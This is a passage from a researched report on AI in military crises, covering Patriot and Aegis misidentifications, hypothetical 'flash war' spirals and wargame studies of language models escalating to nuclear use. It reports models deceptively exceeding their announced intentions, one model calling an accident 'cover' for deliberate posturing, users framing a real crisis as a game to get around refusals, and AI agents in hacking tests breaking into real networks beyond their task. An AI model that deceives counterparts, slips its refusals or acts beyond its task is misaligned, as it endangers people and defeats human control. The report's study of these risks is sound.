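The comparison with the Yinhe is weaker evidence about AI's effect on speed than it seems. Diplomats had weeks to arrange a search in 1993, whereas the boarding party in 2026 was preparing before anyone had properly checked the report. But the United States was at war in 2026, which probably explains more of the difference than the chatbot does. CNN's account also does not give the time between the analyst's question and the aircraft's departure. AI certainly shortens the analyst's work, and one of CNN's sources said it gets people to a bad idea faster. It doesn't shorten the time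 a specialist needs to reread a manifest, so an operation is more likely to begin before the specialist has finished.

AI can increase the number of false reports even if it makes each report more accurate. Suppose an office writes ten reports a week and 2 per cent contain a serious error. It sends out a bad report about once every five weeks. With AI, it writes 50 reports a week and halves the error rate to 1 per cent, so it sends out a bad one every two weeks. Its readers also have five times as much to read and no more time to question it. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before but gave no count. Without a count, and a figure for reports that people wrote without AI, nobody can tell whether AI has made false intelligence more or less common.

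The clearest difference is that a chatbot's error is harder to trace. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA could ask its officers how they had located the building, and they could explain. A chatbot will also explain itself when asked, but it generates the explanation the same way it generated the original answer, so the explanation may not describe what caused the error. It may also answer the same question differently the next day or after an update. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Feng that analysts must still check information against several sources. To do that with a chatbot's finding, they need to know which documents the chatbot used.

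Software can also keep better records than people do. A system that saves the question, the model's version and every document it retrieved would let a reviewer reconstruct an answer more exactly than an officer could from memory. Officials traced the false cargo claim to the chatbot once they looked into it, so its source could be recovered, but the document the commanders had in front of them didn't identify it.

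## Weapons that react faster than people can intervene

Preparing to board the Chinese ship took long enough that officials could reread the report behind the operation and call it off. An air-defence crew may have a minute to decide whether the object on its screen is a missile. Automating the defence speeds up the response but leaves less time to discover that the computer has mislabelled the object.

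### From detection to firing

The American Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. Hawley, a US Army psychologist and air-defence specialist with more than 35 years of experience, describes how it works in *Patriot Wars* (2017). A radar detects an object, and a computer classifies it by its flight path and other characteristics. The crew adds outside information, such as whether friendly aircraft are due back, and applies the rules of engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, which specialists call having a human in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which they call having a human on the loop. In either mode, the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

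The modes differ most when the operator does nothing, for example because of confusion or distraction. The weapon then does not fire in semi-automatic mode but can fire in automatic mode.

Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for defending against a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step, so crews switched the mode on against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. The army left the war with great confidence in the system. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning about overreliance on automation, but it had little effect.

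### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery sent a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both British airmen.

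The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery could also have used a simpler, unencrypted query, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

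American investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew made the final decision but relied on the computer's label. As an ally, Britain had no reason to see the shot as escalation, so the Patriot does not fully meet the definition of an unintended actor. It would have met the definition if the same error had brought down a neutral country's aircraft.

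After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any shot. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead of a missile, and the pilot died. Under the commanders' safeguard, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to shoot, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

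The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Its batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably stopped every one. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken shootdowns were about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements. Missile warnings have the same problem, because real attacks are so rare that even a low error rate can make a large share of warnings false.

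The board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley agrees that crews need better training, but doubts that people can reliably supervise a machine that is nearly always right. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Similar errors occurred in later tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley still supports a high level of automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who tried to approve every shot could not keep up.

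The problem extends beyond Patriot. In December 2024 an American warship shot down a US Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both aviators ejected safely.

### The airliner that was climbing

Fifteen years before the Patriot shootdowns, an American crew made the opposite mistake and disregarded a correct display. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. The ship carried Aegis, the navy's most advanced air-defence system. Seven minutes after the crew detected the airliner, Captain William Rogers decided to shoot it down. All 290 people aboard died.

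The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis had collected accurate data. But an operator picked up a military transponder code, probably from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and identified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter. A petty officer then reported several times that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up, although his console showed it climbing. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the console in front of him. Rogers, who was busy with the speedboats, had less than a minute to make the final decision.

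Medical experts suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfilment", in which someone already convinced that an attack is under way may reject information that contradicts that belief, especially when tired and under stress.

The navy historian Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, gives a different explanation. Rogers asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474. But the computer had given the airliner a new number and reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. Rogers was told that 4474 was descending, which was true of the jet but not of the airliner. A Naval Postgraduate School study, *The Vicennes incident*, also examined whether swapped track numbers could have caused the confusion. The swap helps explain the first report, but does not easily explain why the petty officer repeated it while his own console showed the airliner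 climbing. If the swap contributed, Aegis was an unintended actor even though its radar was accurate.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. He still recommended that the ship's large display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

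Commander David Carlson of the nearby frigate USS Sides correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, because it was climbing, was emitting no fighter radar signals and did not react when he pointed a missile radar at it. According to Cox, he did not tell Vincennes because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew a better picture than he had.

More human judgement would not reliably have prevented both kinds of disaster, because the Patriot crew needed to doubt its computer and the Vincennes crew needed to believe its own. Rogers had also made the situation harder by pursuing the speedboats into Iranian waters, against standing orders. According to Cox, Iranians still believe Rogers shot down the airliner deliberately.

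### When automated systems react to each other

Patriot and Aegis dealt with aircraft whose pilots did not know they were targets. If two opposing forces automate their responses, each system also has to react to the other. *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) relays a hypothetical case in which Estonian and Russian soldiers are patrolling their border with armed robots. An Estonian soldier trips and fires by accident. The Russian robot treats the shots as an attack, and within a second both robots are firing at people.

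Financial markets have already experienced a spiral between automated systems. On 6 May 2010, a large sale of stock-index futures in the American market led trading programs to pass the falling contracts rapidly back and forth, which pushed prices down further. Human investors made the fall worse by joining the selling. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent, much of it within minutes, and roughly $1 trillion in market value disappeared before prices largely recovered. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* uses this "flash crash" to illustrate how reactions that make sense for each participant can together produce a disaster.

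A simple example shows how this could happen with weapons. Suppose two countries fly armed drone patrols along a disputed border. Each programs its drones to answer fire in proportion, plus a margin of 20 per cent to discourage further shooting. One drone fires ten rounds by mistake. The other patrol replies with 12, the first answers with about 14, and so on. The size of response number n is

10 × 1.2ⁿ

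The fourth response is about 21 rounds, more than double the original burst. The thirteenth is about 107, more than ten times the original. If each response takes five seconds, the patrols reach that point in 65 seconds, about as long as the Patriot crew had to identify the Tornado. If a person took ten minutes to approve each response, the patrols would need more than two hours to reach it, and someone would have time to telephone the other side.

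The spiral depends on both rules, so an engineer who tested either system alone would see only a reply 20 per cent larger than the attack. If the second country instead answered with 20 per cent less fire than it received, each pair of responses would multiply the fire by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the exchange would slowly die down. But armed forces keep such rules secret, so neither designer could be sure what the combination would do. Removing the 20 per cent margin might not prevent the spiral. If both sides' sensors counted six shots for every five fired, two strictly proportionate rules would produce the same result.

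Real drones would run out of ammunition, and a sensible designer would cap the response or add an automatic pause. These limits make a "flash war" less likely than the market analogy suggests. However, no authority can stop both armies the way an exchange can halt trading for everyone. The cause of the 2010 flash crash is still disputed despite detailed trading records, so investigators might also struggle to explain a clash between secret weapons.

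### India's accidental missile

On 9 March 2022 an Indian missile flew into Pakistan, and Pakistani officials had to judge whether India had fired it deliberately. It was almost certainly a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, and AI played no part in the launch. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022), Pakistan's air force tracked it for less than seven minutes, about three over India and almost four over Pakistan, before it crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and hurt nobody.

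India dismissed three officers for breaking procedures, as DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) reported. Its air force later told a court that the crew had not detached the missile's combat connectors before moving the launcher, according to The Economic Times. One of the dismissed officers accused colleagues of overriding safety warnings, which the air force denied.

Pakistan had several reasons to suspect an accident. Frank O'Donnell, a specialist on South Asian nuclear forces, points out in *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell* (South Asian Voices, 2022) that India had fired only one missile, without accompanying troop movements or unusual military communications. The countries were also at peace. But some evidence may have come only after the crash. O'Donnell thinks Pakistan was watching the launch site closely and may have seen that the missile had no warhead. Pakistan,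 however, placed the launch near Sirsa, while Indian officials placed it near Ambala, about 175 kilometres away. The Federation finds the Indian account more likely, which makes it doubtful that Pakistan had seen the preparations.

It is uncertain how close Pakistan came to retaliating. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) said Pakistan had prepared a similar missile but held back because something seemed wrong. War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch* describes media accounts in which Pakistan considered retaliating until it found no meaningful damage at the crash site. If those accounts are right, Pakistan's restraint depended partly on where the missile happened to land. There is better evidence that Pakistan put strike aircraft and frontline bases on alert, reportedly for several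 days.

India could have helped by calling Pakistan at once on the hotline between their armies, but it reportedly did not, and it took two days to acknowledge the accident publicly. It first blamed a technical malfunction and later human error. The Pakistani analyst Kazmi was still questioning India's explanation after the dismissed officer went to court.

The same missile would have looked much more like an attack in February 2019, when Pakistan had captured an Indian pilot and India had reportedly threatened a missile attack unless Pakistan returned him unharmed. Suppose the signs Pakistan saw in 2022 were ten times as likely after an accident as after a deliberate launch. Those signs would lower an initial 1 in 100 chance of a deliberate launch to about 1 in 1,000, but if officials in a crisis started at 1 in 2, the chance would fall only to 1 in 11. An Indian government lawyer later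 told a court that the misfire could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*, though the lawyer was defending the dismissals and had reason to stress the danger.

If a single autonomous weapon malfunctioned, that might also look like an accident. But if a whole patrol used the same faulty software, many drones could cross a border together and look like a planned attack. In September 2025, around 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace during an attack on Ukraine. Polish leaders called the incursion deliberate, partly because of the number of drones. Russia denied targeting Poland, and Belarus said electronic jamming had sent drones off course. NATO aircraft shot down some of the drones, and Poland asked its allies for formal consultations instead of striking back.

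### When the losses are only machines

Replacing crews with machines could make restraint easier, because a government that loses a drone has no deaths to avenge. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Commanders can also wait longer before firing when no crew is at risk. Captain Will Rogers of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, fired partly because he believed his sailors were in danger. A commander could let an uncrewed ship take the first hit.

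This is an advantage, but it protects only the people who would have been aboard. An automated ship could still kill everyone on an airliner. The 2022 missile crash caused no deaths, and the Federation of American Scientists is certain that Pakistan would have found restraint harder if people had died.

Cheap machines may also cause more incidents, because governments will send them to places where they would not risk a crew, and rivals will be more willing to shoot at them. Suppose a border has two clashes a year between crewed aircraft, each with a 10 per cent chance of leading to a wider fight. The yearly risk of a wider fight is 19 per cent. If drones cut the chance per clash to 2 per cent but increase the number of clashes to 12, the yearly risk rises to about 22 per cent. Nobody has good enough figures to say whether the lower risk per clash or the greater number of clashes would have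 the larger effect in practice.

Restraint also requires a person who has time to reconsider. Trump had hours to reconsider the strikes on Iran. The drone patrols in the earlier example would count incoming rounds and respond the same way whether or not anyone had died.

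## How people and language models behave in simulated crises

Researchers can't start a real crisis to see how people would use military AI, so they run wargames, in which players act as leaders or commanders and respond to invented events. In recent years they have also put language models in charge of simulated countries. The results vary widely. In three studies from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers in one, in 64 per cent of its games in another and in almost every answer in the third. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers designed the games.

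### Games with human players

In a wargame that RAND ran for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of AI and autonomous forces led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve. This resembles Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, but the signal works only if the enemy notices the change and understands the reason for it. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

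RAND calls this work exploratory. The game's designers decided how its machines behaved, so the result shows that fast weapons could go further than their owners intended, but not how often real weapons would. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* adds that gaps in intelligence about an adversary's algorithms raise the risk of escalation once fighting has begun.

People can also escalate because they expect too much of a new technology. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Schneider describes earlier research in which wargames put players on the brink of nuclear war with no clear way to win or back down. The players then received a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command and control, along with a warning that nobody knew how far its effects would reach or how long they would last. Players "wished away the uncertainty" and used it. Those who knew least about nuclear strategy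 were the most likely to use the weapon and to attack the enemy's nuclear arsenal.

In Schelling's terms, these players had convinced themselves that striking first would harm them less than it might. Schneider expects AI to inspire similar overconfidence, particularly in young soldiers and inexperienced leaders. This is plausible, but the weapon in these games was not AI, and the article does not give the size of either effect.

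Games can also help experts compare precautions. In a tabletop game about uncrewed vehicles, run by CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution, participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols even if China refused, according to Breaking Defense.

### The first tests of language models

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. They tested five models and ran each one ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack.

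All five models escalated early and tended towards arms races, and none reduced tensions over the course of a simulation. Nuclear attacks were rare but unpredictable. The most aggressive model, GPT-4-Base, was also the only one not trained on people's ratings of its answers. A nuclear attack scored 60 points and a peaceful step −2, so a few extreme acts could produce a high average.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The experts acted as members of the US National Security Council. They chose among options from diplomacy to invasion, but had no nuclear weapons. In the first of two moves, they also set rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. Different teams received different descriptions of the weapon.

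People and models behaved alike on about half of the 21 possible actions and differently on the rest. How aggressive a model was depended partly on whether the researchers asked it to write out the team's discussion or only state the team's actions. The imaginary team members barely interacted, and the models did not reproduce the effect of players' backgrounds and preferences. A simulated council may therefore lack a colleague who objects, as Arkhipov did aboard B-59. The study shows that models are poor substitutes for a room of experts, but it does not show that they are always more aggressive than people.

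A model's caution may also encourage an opponent to escalate. NSI's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a game in which a human team playing China faced two American councils, one run by AI and the other by people. The China team backed down against the human council, but when it faced the AI council it attacked Kinmen and Matsu, two island groups held by Taiwan, in preparation for an invasion. NSI thinks the AI council encouraged the attack by signalling that it wanted to minimise confrontation. However, the AI council also ignored some questions, and a single comparison can't rule out other explanations for the attack.

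### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games between GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions in words.

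Claude crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use, a limited strike on a military target, in 86 per cent of its games. Gemini did so in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they took, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Threats did little to restrain opponents, who de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

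Nuclear use looks more common when counted by game than by decision. With two players per turn, the 329 turns produced about 650 choices. Excluding the last turn of each game, the models chose a tactical nuclear strike or something worse in 28 of roughly 600 choices, or about 5 per cent. They often struck on the last turn, so the share across all turns was probably higher.

The rules help explain why nobody conceded. After each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. A game could end in conquest, surrender, mutual destruction or a time limit, but not in a negotiated settlement. Threats to destroy cities shifted less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the first tactical strike made later threats more effective. The models had no access to the numbers behind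 these rules, but they could track which side was gaining territory.

The briefings also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, they warned leaders that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn of that scenario, the only time any model did so in the tournament. Claude, given the same kind of briefing, began by returning its forces to their starting positions. Its reasoning was that flawed intelligence might lead it to start the war it was trying to prevent.

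Payne argues that the historical setting did not determine the results, since the three models behaved so differently in it. Their behavior is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but it does not show that any of them would use nuclear weapons as readily if the instructions were neutral and the rules rewarded a settlement.

### How deadlines changed GPT-5.2

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with deadlines.

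In one contest over mineral rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn and reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. A last-minute strike could bring victory without later consequences because the game ended after that turn. In a real crisis, people would have died and the other side could retaliate the next day.

As Payne acknowledges, the deadline may not have caused the whole change, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. These included an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, whereas the open-ended games concerned alliances and rising powers. There is some evidence that the deadline itself mattered, since GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline. A stronger test would be to run every scenario many times both with and without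 a deadline.

GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in two games, both times because a built-in accident rule replaced its choice with an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", in the other. Some of the paper's footnotes describe the resulting attacks as GPT-5.2's choices. Payne's table of threshold crossings also includes both accidents, so its figures for tactical nuclear use may include some accidental crossings.

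The accident rule could raise an action by at most three steps. The worst accident would have turned a single tactical strike into a threat against cities rather than their destruction. GPT-5.2 risked an accidental all-out war because it had already escalated to within three steps of one.

### Accidents that looked deliberate

The rule applied only to nuclear-level actions, including threats. It had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of taking effect, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. The model whose action had changed was told that it was an accident, but its opponent was told only the action.

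The instructions prompted models to consider telling the other side about their accidents, but none ever did. Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Opponents treated the accidents as intentional. After one of Claude's accidents, for example, GPT-5.2 attributed "a consistent escalation bias" to Claude. Payne compares this with the familiar human error of explaining others' behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances.

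The simulation's record of past moves used the label "significant past deceptions" for large nuclear escalations beyond what a model had announced, apparently even when they were accidents. Opponents therefore had little reason to see them as unintended. The models also exceeded their announced intentions on purpose. When Claude took an action in the middle of the escalation ladder, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time.

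Suppose a country has a 10 per cent chance of an accident on each turn and deliberately exceeds its announcements on 60 per cent of the remaining turns. The chance that any given surprise is an accident is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.16

If the same country deliberately exceeded its announcements on only 5 per cent of those turns, the chance would be 69 per cent. A government that usually does what it announces is therefore more likely to be believed when it says that a weapon malfunctioned. It also has to say so promptly, which India did not do after its missile landed in Pakistan in 2022.

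### One escalation in 720 decisions

An earlier experiment by the same researcher gave nearly the opposite result. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested whether prospect theory describes language models as well as people. In the military scenarios, a model could negotiate for a guaranteed 0.5 points, match the opponent's move for a 50 per cent chance of 1 point, or escalate for a 25 per cent chance of 2 points. All three options were worth 0.5 points on average.

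The models took more risks when they were losing. In an English-language border dispute, they matched the opponent's move 75 per cent of the time when facing a loss and 32 per cent when they stood to gain. But across three scenarios in English, they chose to escalate only once in 720 valid decisions. In a sports scenario with the same odds, they picked the riskiest option 86 per cent of the time when their team was behind. When Payne gave two of the models the choice in purely mathematical terms, they were indifferent between the options. The military wording seems to have made them cautious about the most extreme option.

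Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both of Payne's studies, so a difference between models can't explain the whole contrast. The 2025 experiment had no opponent who could exploit restraint. A model that escalated in that experiment had a 75 per cent chance of gaining nothing, whereas in the 2026 games the more extreme action won territory. Payne left a more capable Gemini model out of the 2025 experiment because it often declined to make military decisions. An experiment that excludes such models may underestimate how often a real user would get a refusal.

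### Eight models and 151 scenarios

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) used many short questions instead of long games. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and the wording of the threat. They gave each model every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

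In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often. The share of answers that recommended either threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for the Chinese model ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model.

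The same model often gave different answers when the researchers repeated a question. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. If a model recommends a nuclear option in one of every five attempts, an officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation. If ten officers each ask once, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will see it, and that officer may mistake a chance result for the model's consistent recommendation.

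Consistency does not guarantee restraint, however. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often.

The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on how the scenario was worded. On average, models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the models' answers sometimes reflected them. Of the answers for China that the researchers examined in detail, a quarter mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike significantly raised the share of nuclear choices for only three models, by about 8 percentage points at most.

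The study has no human answers for comparison, and its fixed options leave out steps such as consulting allies or asking for more information. In a small sample of escalation questions, models that were allowed to reject the listed options did so 19 per cent of the time. Most of the alternatives they proposed combined or qualified those options.

### Asking in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language of a prompt can strongly affect a model's advice. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Launching always won the game, and the opponent could not retaliate. Touchent ran each combination of model, language and situation 30 times.

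When its side was winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When neither side was ahead, it launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was losing badly, language made little difference, and it launched in 97 per cent of runs in English and 90 per cent in Japanese. Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when it was winning, but five other models launched in most runs in either language.

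To find out why, Touchent told Claude which language to reason in. Given an English prompt, Claude launched 93 per cent of the time while winning if it reasoned in English, but 37 per cent of the time if it reasoned in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often brought up moral consequences and lost lives, which were not in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have shaped these associations, but nobody has tested this against the models' training data.

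The instruction to reason in English had no strategic content, but it raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. There is no simple rule about which languages make models peaceful. French made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less likely to launch when it was winning, but in Payne's 2025 study models chose to escalate 12 times in about 245 decisions in French, compared with once in 720 in English. An allied headquarters that works in several languages would have to test its model in each one.

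### Why the results differ

The 2026 studies all included GPT-5.2, which makes it possible to compare their designs.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | What a nuclear strike could achieve | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Nothing, since the exercise ended with the answer | Under 2 per cent of answers |
| Payne | Lead a country through a whole crisis | Gain territory, at the risk of retaliation | 64 per cent of games |
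| Touchent | Advise on the last move of a board game | Certain victory without retaliation | 93 to 100 per cent of answers |

Part of the gap comes from calculating rates per game in one study and per answer in the others. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn has a 28 per cent chance of using them at least once in 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games. The scoring probably explains much of the large difference that remains, since GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons most often where they guaranteed victory and least often where they achieved nothing.

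The role given to a model matters too. Touchent presented the decision as an academic game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. Touchent also told the models that their leaders expected them to win. A person who drops a nuclear bomb in a board game has not shown that they would kill millions of people, and a model's choice in a game is similarly hard to interpret. But users could describe a situation as an exercise, either because they are training or to get around a refusal in a real crisis, and the model might then give much more aggressive advice.

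### Simple ways to reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested ways an ordinary user could limit escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to repeat the calm scenario from the 2024 eight-country simulation. They expected such a model to be hard to restrain.

Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking the model to write about de-escalation strategies before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions cut the score by 28 per cent, while a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent.

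With the de-escalation prompt, nuclear attacks fell from an average of 0.08 per country in each simulation to zero. Across eight countries and ten simulations, that is a drop from about six attacks to none. Tensions still rose over the 14 days under every measure.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that users can change a model's behaviour with little effort. A hostile or careless prompt might change it just as easily in the other direction. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave way to every demand could have scored well. This omission seems important because, in NSI's game, the AI council's caution may have encouraged the China team to attack.

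Lowering the temperature makes a model more predictable and therefore easier to test, but it can also lead the model to repeat the same bad recommendation to everyone who asks. Both the temperature setting and the de-escalation prompt are worth testing on current models, with people judging whether the advice is good.

### From a simulated leader to a real adviser

In most of these simulations, the model's choice took effect automatically, whereas a staff officer's chatbot affects a decision only if someone acts on what it writes. If a model recommended a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of its answers, and leaders adopted one in 100 of those recommendations when they would otherwise have done something milder, the model would change 0.2 per cent of the decisions. If they adopted one in ten, it would change 2 per cent. None of the studies measured how often real staff would follow such advice,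 so they can't show how often a model would become an unintended actor.

The studies also mostly tested how models responded to crisis descriptions that someone else had written. In the Chinese ship incident, the chatbot caused trouble by describing the situation incorrectly, and nobody has reported that it recommended boarding the ship. A model that avoided escalation in every simulation could still have misread the cargo manifest. Armed forces therefore need to test a model's factual accuracy separately from its recommendations.

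It is also unclear which human behaviour the models should be compared with. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use "remarkably high" by historical standards, but real leaders were not trying to win a game. According to an article in War on the Rocks, wargames give human players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action, and researchers normally run them only a few times, with uncontrolled variables. Schneider's human players were also willing to attack nuclear arsenals. The fairest comparison would give people and models the same briefings, rules and options, as Lamparth and colleagues tried to do.

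Simulations provide better evidence when researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same. Touchent's comparison shows that the language of reasoning can affect a decision, although its launch rates are weak evidence about real wars. Researchers can also ask a model the same question repeatedly to check, before anyone uses it in a crisis, whether it is too inconsistent to rely on.

These findings also go out of date quickly. Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, which were replaced long ago. By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also released newer models than GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the newer models might be more or less restrained. Hegseth wants American forces to have new models within 30 days of their public release, so testers would need to repeat their work at that pace. Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios,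 which makes this easier, but they warn that a model can behave differently once an organisation adds its own instructions, documents and tools. It is therefore most important to test the system that officers will use.

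## AI agents that break into real networks without orders

In the simulations, a model that chose badly harmed only an invented country. During 2026, AI agents under test broke into the computers of real organisations, and the agents' developers often found out weeks or months later. None of these incidents is reported to have caused a crisis between states, but they show that an agent can go well beyond its task in the real world, which could start a confrontation.

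### The break-ins of 2026

The developers were measuring how well their models could hack. In a typical test, called capture the flag, an agent must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Testers remove the filters that stop ordinary customers from using the model to hack, because they would distort the measurement. The testers rely instead on isolating the test from the internet.

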